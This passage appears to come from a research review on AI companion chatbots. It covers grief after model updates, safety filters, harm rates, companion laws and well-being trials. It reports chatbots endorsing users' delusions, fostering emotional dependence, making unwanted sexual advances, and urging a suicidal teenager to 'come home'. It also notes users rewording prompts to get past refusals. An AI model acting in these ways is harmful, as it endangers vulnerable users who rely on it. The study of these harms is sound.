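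| Experiment | Imagined update | Mourning (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Companion unchanged | 8 |
| First | Unchanged, with an option to go back | 16 |
| First | Companion turns cold and rejects the user | 51 |
| First | Turns cold, with an option to go back | 39 |
| Second | Companion unchanged | 14 |
| Second | Understands language better | 21 |
| Second | Can talk to thousands of users and is in love with over 600 of them | 40 |

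Participants predicted that they would mourn less if they could restore the old companion, but still far more than if nothing had changed. When nothing had changed, offering the option slightly increased the mourning they predicted, perhaps because it led them to suspect a hidden change. They predicted a little mourning even after a simple improvement in language. These predictions were about an imagined event, and people often misjudge how they will feel. In the first experiment, most participants had no paid subscription and thought of their companion as a friend, so they may have been less attached than Replika's subscribers.

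### GPT-5 and refusals of romance

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and cut off most users' access to the older model. Thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. It later scheduled the final shutdown for February 13, 2026, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. The article describes Huiqian Lai's analysis of 1,482 protest posts, in which users mourned the model much as people mourn a friend.

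Lee and colleagues interviewed 13 people, most of whose companions had run on ChatGPT. Some said GPT-5 lacked GPT-4o's sense of humor and spontaneity. The team also studied a forum for people with AI partners, where a third of the discussion concerned model changes or ways of coping with them. Sentiment on the forum fell only slightly when GPT-5 came out, but its trend changed from positive to negative and stayed negative.

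Participants objected to the safety limits as well as the new personality. They said that ChatGPT now broke off affectionate conversations with refusals or stock safety messages, and one felt mocked for "oversharing". OpenAI had started sending some sensitive conversations, particularly those involving emotional distress, to a different model. Someone who relied on a companion for comfort could therefore lose its familiar manner when they were most upset.

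Few of them ended the relationship. One wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid a refusal. Others repeated phrases from earlier chats to bring back the old personality, or copied their records to Claude, Gemini or Grok. Some praised Grok for having fewer limits. But in the tests of delusional conversations described earlier, Grok 4.20 endorsed users' delusions far more often than GPT-5.4 did. A limit that drives a vulnerable user to another service could leave that user less safe.

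Two of the 43 people who answered the team's survey preferred GPT-5, and one was glad that the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". The team recruited among enthusiasts, so the survey probably understates how common such views are.

Some users also notice changes when no update has taken place. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), another study of the same forum, 22% of the discussions about models concerned a companion's personality drifting within a single version. Studies that compare posts before and after a known date will miss this kind of distress.

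### Distress across nineteen disruptions

Do and colleagues had enough forum data to study 19 of their 30 cases. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 subreddits, from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after it. Software estimated what share of each day's posts expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and scored the language of grief separately. Their statistical model has this form:

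expected level = baseline + earlier trend + changes in control forums + jump at the disruption + change in trend afterwards

The control forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, account for events that affect all of Reddit. The jump in each measure estimates the immediate effect of a disruption. On average, anxiety, stress and suicidal expression jumped, and the language of grief became more intense. Several measures jumped more when a disruption took away something that had sustained the relationship, and when the company offered no help, such as a way to export conversations.

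These averages do not apply to updates in general. Except for complete losses of access to a companion, the researchers included only disruptions with an existing record of users reacting badly, so some rise in distress was almost guaranteed. The software also relies on patterns of words, so it may score "she died" as grief whether the writer is heartbroken or being sarcastic about an update. The comparison between kinds of disruption is more informative, but 19 cases are few for separating the effects of four risk factors.

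### When one safeguard prevents and causes harm

Replika's 2023 restriction appears to have reduced one harm and caused another. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi found that complaints of sexual harassment in its app reviews fell sharply afterwards. On Reddit, however, grief and anger rose. Many reviewers had asked for a friend and received unwanted sexual advances, whereas many of the Reddit users had paid for a romantic partner that the restriction took away.

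Counting complaints about unwanted intimacy together with complaints about refused intimacy can hide a safety filter's effect on both. Suppose that, in one month, 50 users complain of unwanted advances and 10 complain that their companion refuses romance. The company adds a filter, and the next month the numbers are reversed. If both complaints are coded as "distress from a romantic partner", the total is 60 in each month, and a designer would conclude that the filter had done nothing. A designer who assumed that all 60 complaints were about over-intimacy might make the filter stricter, which would help the 10 users who still receive unwanted advances but hurt the 50 whose companions refuse romance.

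Researchers could avoid this by recording whether the user wanted more or less closeness, whether the complaint followed a change by the company, and whom the user blames. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read roughly 800 posts about the end of a relationship with a companion and found that many users distinguish the companion from the platform that runs it. One user described companions as "trapped behind the Safety Layer". These users blame the company, which Agarwal and colleagues could not record because they coded harms by the companion's role.

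The number of such posts is uncertain. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to label posts in five forums and report more than 80,000 about endings. But when the two lead researchers read a random sample of 500 posts, they found 50 about endings. At that rate, the forums would contain about 31,000 posts about endings.

Grief after a restriction may not be a harm of the restriction. It may show how dependent the user had already become, and an unpleasant month could be worth it if the user's next year is better. That is probably true of some users. The existing studies don't show how many, because Do and colleagues looked only at the 14 days after each disruption and De Freitas's team at about a month. Researchers would need to follow the same people for much longer, including those who leave the forums.

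### Four traits and their possible effects

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, offer a way to think about losing a companion and being unable to leave one together. They trace paths from causes, such as a company's wish to keep its users, to a trait of the companion, and from the trait to harms. They discuss four traits in detail and fourteen more briefly:

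| Trait | Possible causes | Possible harms | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No natural endpoint | Software does not age, and companies profit from keeping users | Guilt about leaving, less autonomy, less contact with people | A companion that grows more independent or whose story ends |
| Vulnerability to shutdown ("product sunsetting") | Low revenue, upkeep costs, no standard way to move a companion | Grief, anxiety, time and money spent on rescuing it | Insurance to keep servers running, or a promise to release the code |
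| High attachment anxiety | Training for engagement, jealous characters in training data, users who choose such characters | Isolation, exhaustion from giving reassurance | Replies that welcome time with other people |
| Tendency to evoke protectiveness | Design for lifelike emotion, training for engagement | Guilt, sacrifices for the AI, reluctance to switch off a dangerous system | No expressions of fear or suffering by default |

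These links are hypotheses, as Knox and colleagues say. Some have a little support. In one experiment they cite, people were more likely to leave a small robot switched on if it had objected to being turned off. Others rest on news stories, forum posts or science fiction. The diagram of causes and effects mostly leaves out links among the harms and from harms back to causes. For example, it would not show how a lonely user might talk to a companion more, see friends less and become lonelier.

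Their definition of harm is demanding for companies. A companion harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would be without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. On the second test, a chatbot that greatly comforts a widower still harms him if a better design would have comforted him and also encouraged him to call his son. This test is useful for designers, who are choosing between versions. But it means that harm need not be a net loss, while users who say a companion hurt them usually mean that it left them worse off overall.

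The first two traits may cause opposite problems. Users may struggle to leave a companion that never ends, but they may also find it hard to cope when one ends suddenly. Knox and colleagues propose addressing both problems with an ending that suits the user. An experiment could test part of this by randomly assigning new users a companion with or without a planned ending after three months, then comparing their guilt, grief and contact with friends half a year later.

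### Comparing safeguards

The simplest proposal is to fit limits to the companion's role, such as ruling out romance when the user has asked for a friend. This would have addressed many of the complaints about Replika without restricting people who wanted a partner. Knox and colleagues would also consider disabling romance and sexual roleplay for minors. But roles change. None of Lee and colleagues' interviewees had set out to form a romance with an AI, and several began with job applications or writing, so a role chosen at the start would not have described their use a few months later.

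Graduated responses would instead depend on the pattern of use. A chatbot might say nothing about one late night, mention the habit after two weeks, and suggest other support if the user also stopped seeing friends. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that hopes to develop something similar. The team is using court documents and simulated conversations to learn how unhealthy attachments develop, and may then alert users or change the chatbot's replies. It has no results yet. False alarms will be a problem, since a person who talks to a companion every night may be well. Such a system also has to monitor intimate conversations for months, which some users will reasonably refuse.

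Giving users control over a companion's memory could help them keep the companion or leave it. The company behind the chatbot Pi let users export their conversations when it turned to business customers, and participants in Lee and colleagues' study relied on their own records to rebuild companions elsewhere. But such records can also prolong grief. One user in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study kept loading archived chats into new versions, watched the companion "die again" each time, and called this an addiction. Export and deletion are both worth offering because only the user can know which they need, though they may not be sure.

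Designs for gentle endings are the most detailed, but they have had little direct testing. Poonsiriwong and colleagues drew screens for a cloud-shaped companion that suggests parting once the user has, for example, contacted a friend despite social anxiety, and then reviews what the user has practiced. They based this partly on their finding that people who chose to end the relationship seemed to reach closure more easily, but those people may have been readier to leave. If the companion raises the subject first, an attached user could take it as rejection, which caused the most mourning in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments.

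Advance notice has somewhat better support. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, people who were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended felt less loss than those cut off suddenly, especially if they were strongly attached. Giving notice costs companies little, yet they failed to do so adequately in 20 of the 30 disruptions. Of these measures, notice and an export tool seem the easiest to justify now, since neither requires a company to judge whether a relationship is healthy.

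### Companion laws and the Garcia case

Lawmakers have concentrated on suicide, minors and deception. Knox and colleagues reviewed American and European law as it stood in November 2025. California had just passed a law that requires companion chatbots to remind users periodically that they are not human, and requires companies to have protocols to prevent the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Utah's law, which covers only mental health chatbots, requires a similar disclosure, protects users' privacy and limits advertising in the chat.

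One federal bill proposed to ban AI companions for minors, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It is unclear how the European Union's AI Act classifies companions. If regulators treated companions as emotion recognition systems, the products would count as high-risk and their makers would need a risk management system. Knox and colleagues doubt that this category applies, because the Act seems to be aimed at facial and other biometric data. If regulators treated companions as general-purpose models, fewer duties would apply.

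None of the provisions they describe requires a company to warn users before it changes or closes a companion. A grieving user would also struggle to sue, because an American plaintiff claiming purely emotional harm must show that the company "knowingly disregarded an obvious risk of severe emotional harm" and behaved in a way no civilized community would tolerate. An ordinary software update is unlikely to meet that standard.

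Cases involving a death have a better chance. The best known, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after months of intensive conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Shortly before his death, the chatbot asked him to "come home" to it. The lawsuit alleges that the product's design encouraged emotional dependence and lacked adequate safeguards for vulnerable users. Knox and colleagues cite a May 2025 ruling in the case as an example of courts treating failure to warn as a potentially valid claim, at least when a company knew of a danger and did nothing. Such a ruling decides only whether a claim can go forward. In November 2025, this and similar lawsuits were still at an early stage, and no court had found that a companion chatbot caused a user's death.

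The lawsuits led Character.AI to announce in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat. It would first limit them to two hours a day. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban much needed but report that several users described it as "absolute hell".

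## How common the harms are and whether the companion causes them

Researchers have reported harm in about a third of heavy users in one set of interviews, in a tenth of the conversations in one collection, and in one in two thousand conversations in another. These figures are compatible because each is a share of something different. None of them shows how many companion users come to harm, or that the companion caused it. The studies best suited to finding causes have mostly found small average effects on well-being, or none.

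### Rates and their denominators

| Evidence | What researchers counted | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey (Elon University) | Often or sometimes feeling worse after talking to AI | 16% | Adults who had recently used AI for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment |
| Interviews (Manoli and colleagues) | Negative consequences, including shame | About a third | 30 heavy users of ChatGPT or Replika |
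| Interviews (Pang and colleagues) | Signs of dependence | 27% | 30 people in a relationship with an AI |
| Posts (*My Boyfriend is AI*) | No mention of harm | 71.0% | 1,506 top-ranked posts |
| | Emotional dependency or addiction | 9.5% | The same posts |
| | Confusion about reality | 4.6% | The same posts |
| Posts (Shen and colleagues) | Conflict with other activities | 19% | 334 relevant entries from a search for chatbot addiction |
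| Posts (Zhu and colleagues) | Difficulty with self-regulation as the main theme | 38.6% | 1,185 posts from forums on chatbot addiction and the dangers of AI |
| Conversations (Nguyen and colleagues) | At least one reliance behavior | 63.2% | 114 donated conversations, without roleplay |
| | At least one harm | 10.5% | The same conversations |
| Conversations (Sharma and colleagues) | False beliefs that had already affected the user | 0.048% | 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations of all kinds |

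Some of the highest rates come from forums about chatbot addiction, where people go because they have a problem. The lowest comes from a general assistant that many people use for programming. Rates per conversation and per person also differ. If each user of an app had 300 conversations a year, one of which went badly, harm would occur in about 0.3% of conversations but affect every user.

A single rate of harm can combine very different experiences. In the interviews by Manoli and colleagues, the negative consequences included shame about the relationship, worry about becoming dependent, and fear that the chatbot had access to private information. Three Replika users had disturbing experiences during roleplay, and one of them had nightmares for days after the chatbot turned to sexualized violence. But all 15 Replika users also described benefits for their mental health, so some of those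 who reported harm may have been better off overall. Even if the 30 interviewees had been a random sample of heavy users, which they were not, the true rate of negative consequences could be anywhere from about 19% to 51%.

### Posts by enthusiasts

*My Boyfriend is AI* covers posts from December 2024 to August 2025 on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, the Reddit forum for people with AI partners. Besides dependency and confusion about reality, some posts described avoiding human relationships (4.3%), worry about manipulation by companies (2.3%), damaged relationships with family or friends (2.1%) and suicidal thoughts (1.7%).

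The 71.0% of posts that mention no harm do not show that 71% of users are unharmed. About a fifth of the discussions were about pictures of users with their companions, and someone who posts a wedding picture has little reason to mention a harm such as lost sleep. The 72.1% of users whom the researchers describe as single likewise include everyone who did not mention a partner.

It is fairer to count only the posts that said enough to judge the companion's overall effect on the user's life, about 31% of the total. More than four fifths of these described a clear benefit, and about a tenth described a clear harm.

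Even this comparison probably favors companions. The forum attracts people who are happy with their companions, and the team could collect only the top-ranked posts. Moderators also ban discussion of whether AI is conscious, so they may have removed posts by people who were confused about this before the team could collect them. The labels, which Claude Sonnet 4 assigned, are also uncertain. When the team repeated the task with GPT-5-nano, the two models agreed on average on only about half of the labels that either one chose for questions that allowed several answers.

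Some of the harms came from other people's reactions. In one post about damaged family ties, relatives responded to news of the AI partner with judgment and rejection. One of Manoli and colleagues' interviewees would not tell his friends and family about his Replika because he expected them to think he was crazy. Less stigma would help these users regardless of how their companions behaved.

### The Taxonomy of Relational Risks

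Nguyen and colleagues designed their Taxonomy of Relational Risks to separate reliance from harm. They listed 14 reliance behaviors from 44 papers and, after a separate search, 35 harms from 69 papers. A user's distress counts as harm only if the conversation links it to the AI. For example, sadness because the companion seems to have lost interest would count, but sadness about a divorce would not.

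The team removed 41 donated transcripts that contained only storytelling roleplay, which left 114 from 110 adults. Three to five coders independently labeled each transcript message by message, then reviewed the combined labels and kept those that a majority supported. Before this review, the median agreement between coders (Krippendorff's alpha) was .76. The team could calculate alpha for 36 codes, and it was at least .60 for 34 of them. The 13 codes without an alpha were all harms that never appeared in the final data.

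At least one reliance behavior appeared in 72 conversations and at least one harm in 12. These are some of the codes:

| Code | Conversations | Share of the 114 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliance behaviors** | | |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | 51% |
| Sharing details of one's private life | 35 | 31% |
| Trusting the AI's personal advice | 22 | 19% |
| Depending on the AI for comfort | 16 | 14% |
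| Deferring to the AI on emotional questions | 13 | 11% |
| Having no need to talk to other people | 5 | 4% |
| Compulsively returning to the AI | 1 | 1% |
| **Harms** | | |
| Negative emotions | 8 | 7% |
| Dependency | 6 | 5% |
| Distress | 6 | 5% |
| Attachment | 5 | 4% |
| Loss of autonomy | 2 | 2% |
| Divorce | 1 | 1% |

The rate of reliance is high partly because some of the behaviors are mild. Asking a character for a story about its life as a spy counted as treating it as a genuine companion. Five of the 72 conversations contained 60.7% of all messages with reliance behavior, and half of the conversations had four or fewer such messages.

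Deference is the code closest to authority. In 13 conversations, users let the AI judge emotionally important matters, such as whether they were overthinking a problem in their relationship. One woman told her companion that she would hold it responsible if she and her boyfriend broke up and everything went badly. The conversation shows how much weight she gave its advice, but not whether she later acted on it against her own judgment.

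Only twelve conversations involved harm, so the true rate in similar conversations could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%. In some of the twelve, the chatbot's behavior was clearly part of the problem. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked his name. He wrote that he was heartbroken and felt it wasn't listening. In other cases, the conversation may only have brought out distress that was already there. One woman felt bad after a chat made her realize she should not have mocked her boyfriend's interests, but her reaction could equally be a sign of good advice.

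The two lists also overlap. "Emotional dependence" is a reliance behavior and "dependency" is a harm, so when the team finds that the two often occur together, it is partly counting the same observation twice.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether open language models could detect the reliance behaviors, which would make much larger studies possible. At least one setup met their standard for 12 of the 14 behaviors. But the test sets had one message showing the behavior for every four that didn't, while only 87 of the 12,726 user messages in the full collection show deference. If a detector found 93% of deferential messages and wrongly flagged 2% of the others, 92% of its flags would be correct in the test, but only about a quarter would be correct in the full collection.

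### What conversations and posts leave out

Researchers who read conversations can see what the chatbot wrote, but not what the user did after closing the app. Nguyen and colleagues found one instance of compulsive return, while 45 of the 334 relevant entries in Shen and colleagues' study described a relapse. The short time covered by many chats explains some of this difference. Among donors whose chats had timestamps, half of the histories covered no more than a few hours, too short to show someone quitting and coming back.

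Users' posts can cover months of companion use and offline consequences such as failed exams and quarrels with family. But people can only report what they notice. A user who lets a companion decide whether her reactions are reasonable may see nothing worth posting about, and one whose companion always agrees with him may think it is perceptive. A researcher coding the conversations could spot both patterns and check whether the chatbot had pressured the user.

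Collecting both from the same people would fill many of these gaps. If someone complained that a companion had talked them into leaving a job, researchers could check who first raised the idea.

### Well-being among Character.AI users

Researchers can also measure people's well-being separately and compare it with how they use companions, so nobody has to judge the companion's effect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In the study, 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI rated their life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, social support and sense of belonging, and 237 of them donated chats.

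Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their relationship with a chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". Among the donors, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. All three measures of companionship were associated with lower well-being when the researchers held overall intensity of use constant. Well-being was 0.48 lower for people whose main reason was companionship and 0.32 lower for those who described a chatbot as a companion, apparently in points on a seven-point scale.

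More intense use of chatbots in general was associated with higher well-being in the survey, but not in the analysis of donated chats. The survey result doesn't mean that long hours are good for people. According to the supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the intensity scale also asked whether participants were proud to tell people they used chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. A contented person who was enthusiastic about chatbots would score high even without spending much time on the app.

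Using chatbots for companionship was more strongly linked to low well-being among people who used them intensely or confided in them a lot. This pattern was significant for only one measure of companionship, whether it was the person's main reason for use.

Participants in the survey also answered a direct question about how chatbots had "negatively impacted" their lives. One said they no longer talked to their husband, and another said they had stayed up until 2 a.m. roleplaying. Others said there had been no negative impact. The question's wording presupposes that chatbots caused any harm, so these answers are perceived harms, like the posts on Reddit. A few of the sample answers describe chatbot users in general rather than the participant, and a chatbot may have written them.

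### Lonely users, distressed posters and chosen roles

People who are already lonely or unhappy may be more likely to seek out a companion chatbot. In the Character.AI survey, participants with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Manoli and colleagues found that Replika users were more depressed than ChatGPT users, with average scores of 4.3 and 3.1. Replika users also reported more loneliness, but the difference was not significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons.

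An invented example shows how large a gap this can produce. Suppose 1,000 lonely people have an average well-being of 4 out of 7, and 1,000 other people have an average of 5. If 20% of the lonely group and 5% of the others use a companion, users will average 4.2 and non-users 4.54. Users will be 0.34 points worse off on average even if the companions had no effect. If the companions raised each user's well-being by 0.2 points, users would still have a lower average than non-users.

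Researchers can adjust for some of these differences. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the size of people's social networks, the gap for those whose main reason for use was companionship was 0.22 points instead of 0.48. The adjusted models also left out intensity of use, so social networks may not explain the whole drop. No adjustment can account for something the survey did not measure, such as a recent divorce.

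The survey also found no sign that companions make up for a lack of friends. People with small networks had lower well-being than people with large ones, and the gap was about the same among those who used chatbots for companionship and those who didn't.

Studies of forum posts can also overestimate or underestimate how common harm is, depending on who posts. Suppose 5% of all users have been harmed. If they are four times as likely as other users to post in a recovery forum, they will write about 17% of its posts. If they are a quarter as likely as other users to post in a forum for happy couples, they will write about 1% of its posts.

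Donated chats can also be unrepresentative. In the Character.AI study, people with lower well-being were more likely to donate their chats, as were those who confided more in chatbots. (According to the supplement's text, donors also used chatbots more intensely, but its table shows the opposite.) The team used a statistical correction for this bias, but collections such as Nguyen and colleagues' may have it too.

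The role a companion plays may also reflect who its user is. In Manoli and colleagues' survey, Replika users were more open to new experiences than ChatGPT users and more inclined to see machines as humanlike, and they had lower incomes and less education. Any of these differences could affect how people fare with a chatbot that acts as a romantic partner or a coach. The comparison of ten roles on Reddit doesn't separate such differences from the effects of the role, and its labels are also uncertain.

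Researchers could randomly assign users to the same chatbot acting as a friend, a coach or a romantic partner, and follow them for several months. This would help separate the effects of the role from differences between the people who choose it. Participants would have to be willing to accept any of the three roles, which would exclude many people who feel strongly about the role they want.

### Twelve months later

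Following the same people over time can help show what came first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. The team, platform and dates suggest that many of these users had also taken part in the earlier survey, so the two studies are probably not independent.

People who used chatbots intensely at the start of the study tended to still do so a year later, and came to use them more for companionship. This suggests that heavy use can lead to companionship as well as result from it. Use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, after the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and current use.

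They did find small indirect links. Intense users at the start were more likely to be intense users at the end, when intense use was associated with lower well-being. Through this link, someone whose use was one standard deviation above average at the start would be only about 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being a year later. For companionship and self-disclosure, the figure was 0.02.

The researchers also argue that chatbots displace time with other people. Intensity of use had a coefficient of −0.17 with in-person social time, which had a coefficient of about 0.14 with well-being. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.02. But the team measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so the order of events is unknown. Someone who became depressed during the year might have stopped seeing friends and started using the chatbot more, which would produce the same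 pattern.

Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not take part in the follow-up, and they may have fared differently. However, 108 of the 439 who did take part had stopped using Character.AI, so the follow-up included some people who quit.

### Randomized trials

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day, so the two groups should on average have been equally lonely at the start. After three weeks, Replika had made no significant difference to users' loneliness, social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller harm or benefit.

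In the Replika group, people who wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano think this may be concerning. But they measured only the size of the impact, not whether it was good or bad. On a scale where 4 was neutral, a harmful 2 and a helpful 6 both counted as an impact of 2. They also did not randomly assign how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so this finding has the same weaknesses as a survey.

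Other experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness, about as much as talking to a stranger and more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal. In a six-week study, college students assigned a wellness-oriented companion had better emotional and general well-being than students without one.

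The result depends partly on what the companion replaces. In another study the paper describes, texting a companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting another person. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the people who texted each other had first met briefly in person. Still, a companion could help someone who would otherwise be alone but leave someone else worse off if it replaces a friend.

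The longer trials described earlier, with relationship-seeking and agreeable chatbots, also found little or no average effect on well-being. But none of these trials can rule out rare, severe harm. If one user in a thousand developed a serious problem, a group of 90 people would have a 91% chance of including no such case. Participants also used a chatbot because researchers asked them to, often for only a few minutes a day. People who choose a companion during a crisis and talk to it all night might react very differently.

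### Experimental support for the three sources of harm

Of the three proposed sources of harm, influence on belief has the strongest experimental support. In the experiments, chatbots affected how certain people were that they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize, with the clearest differences between approving and disapproving chatbots. The experiments did not cover delusions.

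Experimental evidence that over-intimacy causes harm is limited to some possible early signs of dependence, such as sadness when conversations end, a wish for more AI companionship and slower goodbyes. No experiment has shown that a companion's closeness leads to neglected friendships or failed attempts to quit.

The evidence that companions cause harm is weakest for authority. Experiments have tested how readily people follow an AI's advice, but there seems to be no trial that varied a companion's authority and measured harm to users. Researchers could have the same companion either recommend a decision or only ask questions about it, then ask users a few months later what they did and whether they regret it.
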